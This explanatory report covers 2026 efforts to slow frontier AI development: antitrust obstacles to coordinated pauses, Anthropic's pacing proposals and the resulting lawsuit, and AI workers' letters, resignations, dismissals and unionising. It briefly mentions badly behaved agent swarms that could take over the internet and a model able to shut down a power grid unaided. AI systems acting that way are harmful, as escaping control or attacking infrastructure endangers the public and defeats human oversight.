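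Hassabis's market condition would reach much further. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If K3 met the benchmarks, Moonshot would have to pass the review before selling it in the United States. The company might well comply, since the American market is very large. Other countries could then rely on the result instead of repeating the tests. Kahn points out that many countries already do this with medicines, giving a lot of weight to the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration.

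But the condition would mainly protect Americans. In the earlier example, a developer whose model failed could still sell it abroad during the three months it needed to fix it, and earn an extra $600 million. Customers in Brazil or Indonesia would get the dangerous version first. Their governments could prevent this by adopting the same condition, but would then depend on tests that an American body designed and American companies mostly paid for. China would be particularly unlikely to accept that, and might respond by creating its own standards body.

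The threat of losing American sales also wouldn't deter a developer that has none. A Chinese company could publish an open model on a server outside the United States for anyone to download. The American government could stop domestic cloud companies from hosting it but would struggle to stop individuals from running it at home. Hackers anywhere could use it against American targets.

Kahn gives the example of a government that builds a powerful model for its own army. Its developers wouldn't need permission to sell it in the United States, so they could ignore the standards body, yet an accident with the model could still harm people everywhere. Hassabis had hoped that his American body would be a first step towards shared international standards, but a committee of three companies can't negotiate with a foreign defence ministry. Only an agreement between states could cover such a model.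 On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

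## Agreements between AI companies to slow down, and antitrust law

A company gives up more in a slowdown than under any other private standard, because it holds back the product it depends on for revenue. Under Hassabis's proposal, a developer whose model failed a test would have to delay only that model. In a coordinated pause, its competitors would have to stop too, even if their own models had passed, and they would have to believe that everyone else had stopped. Competitors who agree to hold back their products also look a lot like a cartel to an antitrust lawyer.

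### How a coordinated pause would work

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building or releasing similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
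4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work restarts once it meets set safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A finds that its new model can shut down a power grid without human help. A stops work, and so do B and C, whose models are about as capable. If B and C kept working, they could overtake A while it investigated. But somebody has to decide which models count as similar, and B and C would have an incentive to say that theirs were different.

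Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily, under pressure from the public. They could sign a contract with one another to commission outside tests, report failures and pause. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test every developer's models and tell them all when to pause. Or a law could require the pause.

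### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or restricting output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering the justification. If three bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, for example, they lose the case even if they can prove that eating less bread would be good for their customers.

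An agreement to stop developing models looks like a restriction of output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls this a key barrier to cooperation on safety. Judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule, either because they have little experience with the kind of arrangement or because the product couldn't exist without some agreement. The Supreme Court gave the second reason in a case about college football, since teams have to agree on the size of the field before they can play, but it still ruled against the college sports association. AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything, so the first reason looks more promising for them.

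Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and it argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, so a defendant couldn't argue that competition itself was dangerous.

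Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. The harm to outsiders doesn't distinguish AI companies from the engineers very well, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. A better distinction is that the engineers banned price competition permanently, whereas a pause would begin with a failed test and end when the developers had fixed the problem. During the pause, the developers would still compete on price and on the models already on sale.

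Even if a friendly administration promised not to sue, companies that agreed to slow down would still face antitrust risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring their own cases. Private plaintiffs can win triple damages, so if a jury found that a slowdown had cost customers $500 million, the companies would owe $1.5 billion.

### Why a credible pause is easier to prosecute

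Felstead's view of the four versions is roughly this:

| Version | What holds a developer to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | High, with a danger of per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that its competitors also use | Easier to defend, but still serious |
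| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying it |

With a mutual auditor, companies A, B and C sign no agreement with one another. But each has promised to stop when another's model fails, so a court could still find a joint restriction. The companies' best chance of avoiding that finding would be to use an independent auditor whose tests were objective and left no room for discretion.

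The versions that would work best without a law therefore carry the most antitrust risk. To raise the chance of detection (*q* in the two-developer game), the developers have to report failures and let somebody check on them, and to raise the penalty, *p*, they have to agree on what happens to a company that cheats. Prosecutors usually have to infer a cartel from suspicious prices or a few careless emails, but here the companies would have written down who agreed to stop, when, and how they would punish anyone who didn't.

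The repeated version of the game suggests a way around this without a contract, in which each developer holds back for as long as it can see the other doing the same. American courts don't treat such silent coordination as a conspiracy, and Felstead cites a 2007 Supreme Court case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, in support. But the developers would have to watch each other without talking about it, and Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. A developer could help by publishing an outside evaluator's reports on its own training, provided it did so on its own initiative.

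In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, which might make the arrangement an unlawful agreement.

### The protection for standards bodies

American law is more lenient toward companies that write standards together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which Congress extended to standards bodies in 2004, requires courts to judge their standards work by the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

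The act protects the standards body itself but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the body must follow an open and balanced procedure with a right of appeal. ISO and the IEEE would have little trouble meeting this requirement, but the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that three developers are planning might. The act also excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. A standards body could therefore publish a test for dangerous hacking ability with fairly little legal risk, but the act wouldn't protect its members if they then agreed to stop training whenever a model failed the test.

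Felstead suggests that Congress amend the act to allow restrictions that address a specific danger, last for a limited time and are subject to review. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a plan before carrying it out. A 2015 law already lets companies exchange information about hacking threats without violating antitrust law, and it may cover some of the warnings that Frontier Model Forum members send one another.

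Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law hinders less drastic cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, which supports his view. But they tested only models that were already public, and Felstead thinks this may be because they feared antitrust regulators.

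### Waiting for guidance

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may work together, which dated from 2000. They opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines in February 2026 and later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The FTC asked which new technologies and business models needed more guidance, giving information sharing as one example. Several respondents wanted protection for AI companies that cooperate on safety.

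The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not appear to have issued new ones by early December. In November, the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether a joint slowdown needed an exemption or whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety work from collusion.

Developers had some reason to expect sympathy from FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But in September he questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that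 would allow a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a profitable company from competitors.

There is reason to suspect that AI companies might agree to pause for profit, since they could save billions on training while customers kept paying for the existing models. But a pause would also give competitors outside the agreement time to catch up, which makes it a poor way to protect market share. An antitrust exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only pauses triggered by an independent tester and allowed the government to end them.

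### European law

A waiver from Washington wouldn't bind the European Union, where all the leading American developers have customers. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An AI pause would aim to make models safer, while the carmakers' agreement left exhaust dirtier than it could have been, but both involve competitors agreeing to hold back a technology.

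The same article allows some restrictive agreements if they promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable and must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The last condition would be hard for a pause to meet, because a pause would be most useful if every leading developer joined.

European officials don't seem eager to make an exception. In September, the EU's antitrust chief said competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about the companies' plans before deciding whether those plans were a problem.

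### Anthropic's offer

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

Three years later, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The statement appeared in an essay by its research institute, published by June 2026, on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Felstead notes that these terms are sensible for a pause but are also the ones most likely to cause trouble in court.

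The Hugging Face break-in in July made the idea of an agreed slowdown more popular. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a letter that month, employees of AI companies said the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, Fortune (2026) reported.

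On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown himself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could take over the internet. He distinguished "pacing" from halting, since training would continue at a speed that left time to make the models safe. His plan had three steps:

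- Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and needed government support.
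- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, Hassabis was more cautious, and the White House resisted, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that nobody could rely on the industry to restrain itself, and noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) attacked the industry's request for an exemption, which the article's summary calls "a ruse".

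### The lawsuit

Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had breached Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They asked for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint based on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The alleged offer is an essay in which Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the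 request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent.

The complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. If the court applies the per se rule, the plaintiffs can win even if Amodei's essay is sincere. They still have to prove an agreement, and two chief executives can each favour a slowdown without agreeing to one. Lehane's statement may be more damaging than the essay, because it concerns private work between competitors. That work could have been ordinary safety research, which would probably be lawful under the rule of reason, or could have included limits on the speed of development.

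The case could discourage companies even if it fails. A cautious lawyer would now tell executives to say less in public about their competitors' pace, although public conditional promises are one of the few lawful ways for rivals to signal restraint.

### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Because Anthropic made the decision alone, the delay counts as voluntary pausing, the form of slowdown with the least legal risk.

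Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have a tiny effect on the world. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Both views can be right, because Anthropic might lose a good part of its lead over OpenAI while overall progress barely slows, since its researchers keep working on other things and its competitors don't stop.

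In the same model, a less dramatic measure has much larger effects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. The group estimates that if this practice continued as AI took over its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a slowdown agreement should cover how companies use their models internally as well as when they train new ones.

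Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier offer to pause if others did. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but this concern would matter much less if their developers had verifiably stopped too. He also thinks a pause would deprive people of the benefits of AI, which would be true no matter who joined the pause. He now puts more weight on legislation, including government power to block dangerous training. Legislation would deal with the antitrust problem, since a company that slows down to obey a law is not conspiring with its competitors.

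### Checking a pause in another country

Outside evaluators could tell whether a company had slowed down if they could inspect its computers and talk to its staff. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank. This is a good objection to relying on evaluators to make one company behave, but it matters less for a pause between rivals. An evaluator who reported cheating would release the other companies from their promise, and the prospect of a renewed race serves as a penalty for cheating.

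Placing evaluators in a foreign competitor's offices would be much harder. A Chinese developer would be reluctant to let Americans inspect its most valuable research, and the US government would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at OpenAI. The nuclear industry does something similar through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose Atlanta centre covers operators in both the United States and China. But Chinese and American plants don't compete with each other, and their operations aren't expected to determine which country leads in military technology.

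In September, the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei applauded. Each side could use a hotline to warn the other about a runaway model, but not to check that the other had stopped training.

No leading Chinese developer appears to have made a public offer like Anthropic's. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did promise in the Seoul commitments not to develop models whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds, which could in principle require them to pause. Amodei's plan excludes Chinese companies from the second step and leaves the third to governments. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason not to join a slowdown, because a developer several months behind narrows the gap whenever the leaders slow down.

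That limits what American companies can achieve on their own. If Chinese developers carry on as before, the Americans can't delay the most advanced models by more than the length of their lead, however they spread the slowdown. Suppose the Americans are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half. The Chinese developers catch up after 18 months, in which time the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has delayed them by nine months. If the Americans had stopped completely, the Chinese developers would have caught up after nine months, and the delay would have been the same.

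Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months, but in September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To slow down for that long without falling behind, the Americans would probably need either a longer lead or China's cooperation. He hopes to protect the lead with export controls on technology. The Americans may need less of a lead than his figures suggest, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down somewhat if the Americans did.

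Lifland and his colleagues believe that making AI safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than any lead would allow. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The United States would risk using up part of its lead before knowing whether China would agree. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. An international agreement could build on it later, and if each government wrote that agreement into its own law, developers could pause together without breaking antitrust rules.

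## AI workers: letters, resignations and unions

AI companies that agree to stop training models may break antitrust law. Employees who jointly refuse to train them are less likely to, because American antitrust law largely exempts unions. Staff at AI developers haven't yet gone that far, but they have written open letters, resigned publicly and, in London, started to form a union. Their pressure helped end a military contract and remove some gagging clauses, but it has rarely changed how a company tests or releases its models.

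### Project Maven

In 2017, Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The next spring, about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018, the company told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract. A week later, it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

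The protest changed a decision and a rule at Google. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the rule, a list of uses it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a colleague explained the change in a blog post, writing that democracies should lead the development of AI.

Early in 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter to try to stop their own companies from accepting those terms. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused officials of playing the companies off against one another and thought this would fail once employees knew their counterparts' views. The letter could show employees at each company that they had allies at the other, but it couldn't bind either employer.

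Google signed a classified deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful purpose", according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. About 600 employees had opposed the deal, Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said he spent months asking for stronger restrictions before he resigned.

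Google had more than twice as many employees as in 2018, but less than a sixth as many protested. Fear of dismissal may be part of the reason. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel.

### Where staff get their power

A frontier developer depends on a fairly small number of researchers with rare skills. They see worrying test results before outsiders do, and people tend to believe them when they criticise a company that pays them well. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), managers at Google DeepMind's London office worry so much about losing researchers that the office has had no layoffs in years.

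The most dramatic use of this power had no obvious safety benefit. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees also had money at stake in an upcoming share sale that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

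Share grants give staff a reason to oppose anything that would make the company less valuable, including a long pause in AI development. They also make resigning expensive. Suppose a researcher will receive $6 million in shares over the next three years if she stays. Leaving for a university would cost her $2 million a year, on top of any cut in salary.

A competitor might match the whole package, so a threat to leave for one is much more believable. But such a move may not make anyone safer. In the two-developer game, resignations impose a cost, *w*, on a developer that rushes. If both developers rush, the people who leave each one may end up at the other, and the costs roughly cancel out. The founders of Anthropic quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a more careful company, which became one of OpenAI's closest competitors.

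AI may also make researchers easier to replace. In June 2026, Anthropic said its Claude models were writing most of the code it added to its codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). If this trend continues, a strike by researchers will do less damage each year. Staff at DeepMind told Steinhorn that this is why they want a union now.

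### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

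- No agreement may stop people from criticising the company over risks.
- Staff can report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Staff can criticise the company in public as long as they protect its trade secrets.
- The company won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded the first point. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the clause and released former staff from it. The letter came out a couple of weeks later, so it did not cause this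 change.

Later that year, OpenAI published its policy on how employees can raise concerns. Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from speaking publicly about safety. No frontier developer seems to have accepted the fourth principle, which would require it to tolerate some leaks.

Google DeepMind's contracts kept a lifelong ban on criticism for another two years. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, drew attention to the clause when she resigned in October 2026. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she left over Google's existing military contracts rather than fears of a future catastrophe. She came to describe her job of finding ways for AI to save energy on the electricity grid as "building the nice face of the devil".

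According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it didn't apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed new hires' contracts. But an unenforced clause can still silence people, because they can't be sure the company will never enforce it. Researchers demanded changes to the older contracts too, and Steinhorn reports that by 1 December the company was considering amending them retroactively. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Liguori with helping to force this reversal. She did not get Google to reconsider the separate contracts that made her resign.

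### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They said AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

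The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, such as a way for each developer to verify that the others had slowed down too, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote that pacing was a heavy-handed measure that might never be necessary, but that nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Soon after publication, 1,224 people had signed, and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324.

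The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites an early count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These percentages probably understate support among researchers, because the staff numbers include people in jobs such as sales. But signing was easy for people whose bosses had also signed. Even so, a copy of the list made on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, including some at Anthropic.

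OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, ABC7 reported. Because so many executives signed it, the statement was more a joint request to the government than a protest against employers. A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported it and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). But President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September, according to The Straits Times, and his administration doesn't appear to have taken up the request.

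John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the statement but wanted to go further. He added that he would like developers to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, even before the USG [US government] gets involved". The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning goes some way towards this, although Hassabis had proposed a similar body two weeks before the statement came out. Companies might still prefer to wait for the government, given the antitrust lawsuit over the alleged slowdown pact.

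Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, called the statement "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would praise its potential to improve commutes. thezvi agreed that the danger was greater than the text suggested, but thought the vague wording let more people sign. That seems right for a first statement, but the text that 1,300 people endorsed doesn't say when a slowdown should begin, so their employers can support it without changing their plans.

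### The September resignations

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI for three years. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI didn't understand the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic did understand them, but were racing to build superhuman AI first because they believed nobody else would do it responsibly. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of staying quiet.

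The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). On 14 September, Bilal Chughtai, who had worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could "kill us all" and that the time to prevent it might be running out.

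Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Amodei then published a plan to keep building, referring to his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown. The essay came four days after Coxon's posts and may have been partly a response to them. But Anthropic had already offered in June to slow down if others did, and Amodei had signed the July statement, so Coxon probably affected the timing more than the policy.

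A company with more than 5,000 employees loses very little work when one person resigns. The harm comes mostly from the publicity, and a chief executive can reduce it by agreeing with his critic. Coxon's colleagues could have done more harm by leaving with him, but no mass departure followed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

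The three gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

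On 9 October, OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called the matter a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI didn't say what information the researchers had shared.

Both sides agree that the dispute was about how the researchers handled information, but they disagree about whether this was the real reason for the dismissals. A developer needs rules about secrets, since a careless safety researcher could reveal how to get around a model's safeguards. But OpenAI itself investigated the case and decided the punishment, whereas the garment workers forced out of Dress and Dismatic got an outside investigation under the Bangladesh Accord.

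The researchers said they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, the dismissals also hurt outside evaluators, who rely on employees to tell them what to look for. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, but OpenAI kept defending the dismissals.

### What whistleblower laws protect

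A law against retaliation can help staff who don't trust their employer to judge a complaint fairly. The EU and California have laws that cover some AI workers, though the United States has no federal law written for them. Senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but it doesn't appear to have passed by early December 2026.

| | European Union | California |
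|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law |
| Whom they can tell | Their employer or the authorities | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general or federal authorities |
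| Going public | Protected if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger is imminent | Not covered by the frontier AI law |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The EU's rules cover more people, and an employer that dismisses someone who has made a report must prove that the report wasn't the reason. But the person must have reasonable grounds to think someone has broken the law, and a model can be dangerous even if no one has.

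Neither law clearly protects an employee who talks to METR, because METR is neither an employer nor a public authority. The gap is awkward because several developers have promised to rely more on outside evaluators. A legislature could close it by extending protection to employees who talk to approved evaluators.

American federal law protects people who report some other offences, such as securities fraud. An employee could therefore go to the Securities and Exchange Commission if her company misled investors about its models' safety.

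Protection also depends on where the employee works. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has had an online tool for anonymous reports about AI models. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to report a model that her company sells in Europe, but she might not be able to use European law to get her job back.

### A union at Google DeepMind

A union can negotiate on behalf of people who would be afraid to complain alone. Few American technology workers belong to one. Steinhorn cites official figures of 3.7 per cent membership in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 10 per cent in other jobs. Google employees in the United States formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't recognise it for collective bargaining, but the union has negotiated agreements for Google's contractors, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize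 Over Military AI Deals*.

The most advanced union drive at a frontier developer is at Google DeepMind in London. The Pentagon deal and Google's work for Israel prompted it. Fortune (2026) made clear that there had been no general vote among DeepMind's employees, although The Next Web reported in spring 2026 that 98 per cent of the company's British workers had voted to unionise. In May, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff. Google refused but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

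The talks didn't satisfy the unions. On 12 November, they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

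By 1 December, staff expected to vote soon. Steinhorn says there are 1,200 employees and that the union needs more votes in favour than against. The organisers hope that over half will vote, in which case just over 300 votes in favour could be enough.

Their demands include an end to military uses of Google's AI, the return of the weapons pledge that Google dropped in 2025, an independent ethics body, and the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That right resembles workers' right under the Accord to refuse to enter an unsafe building, except that the danger is to other people. Professional codes of ethics could help define which refusals are reasonable.

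Google DeepMind's lawyers say staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company accepts. They have a strong case because when the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the employer has to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays. The union would have to win anything else through its members' bargaining power. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant maintenance, although she didn't think a strike was close.

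So far, the campaign hasn't changed any decision about military work. Employees told Steinhorn that managers had become more cautious with the organisers, perhaps because of the bad publicity over Liguori's contract.

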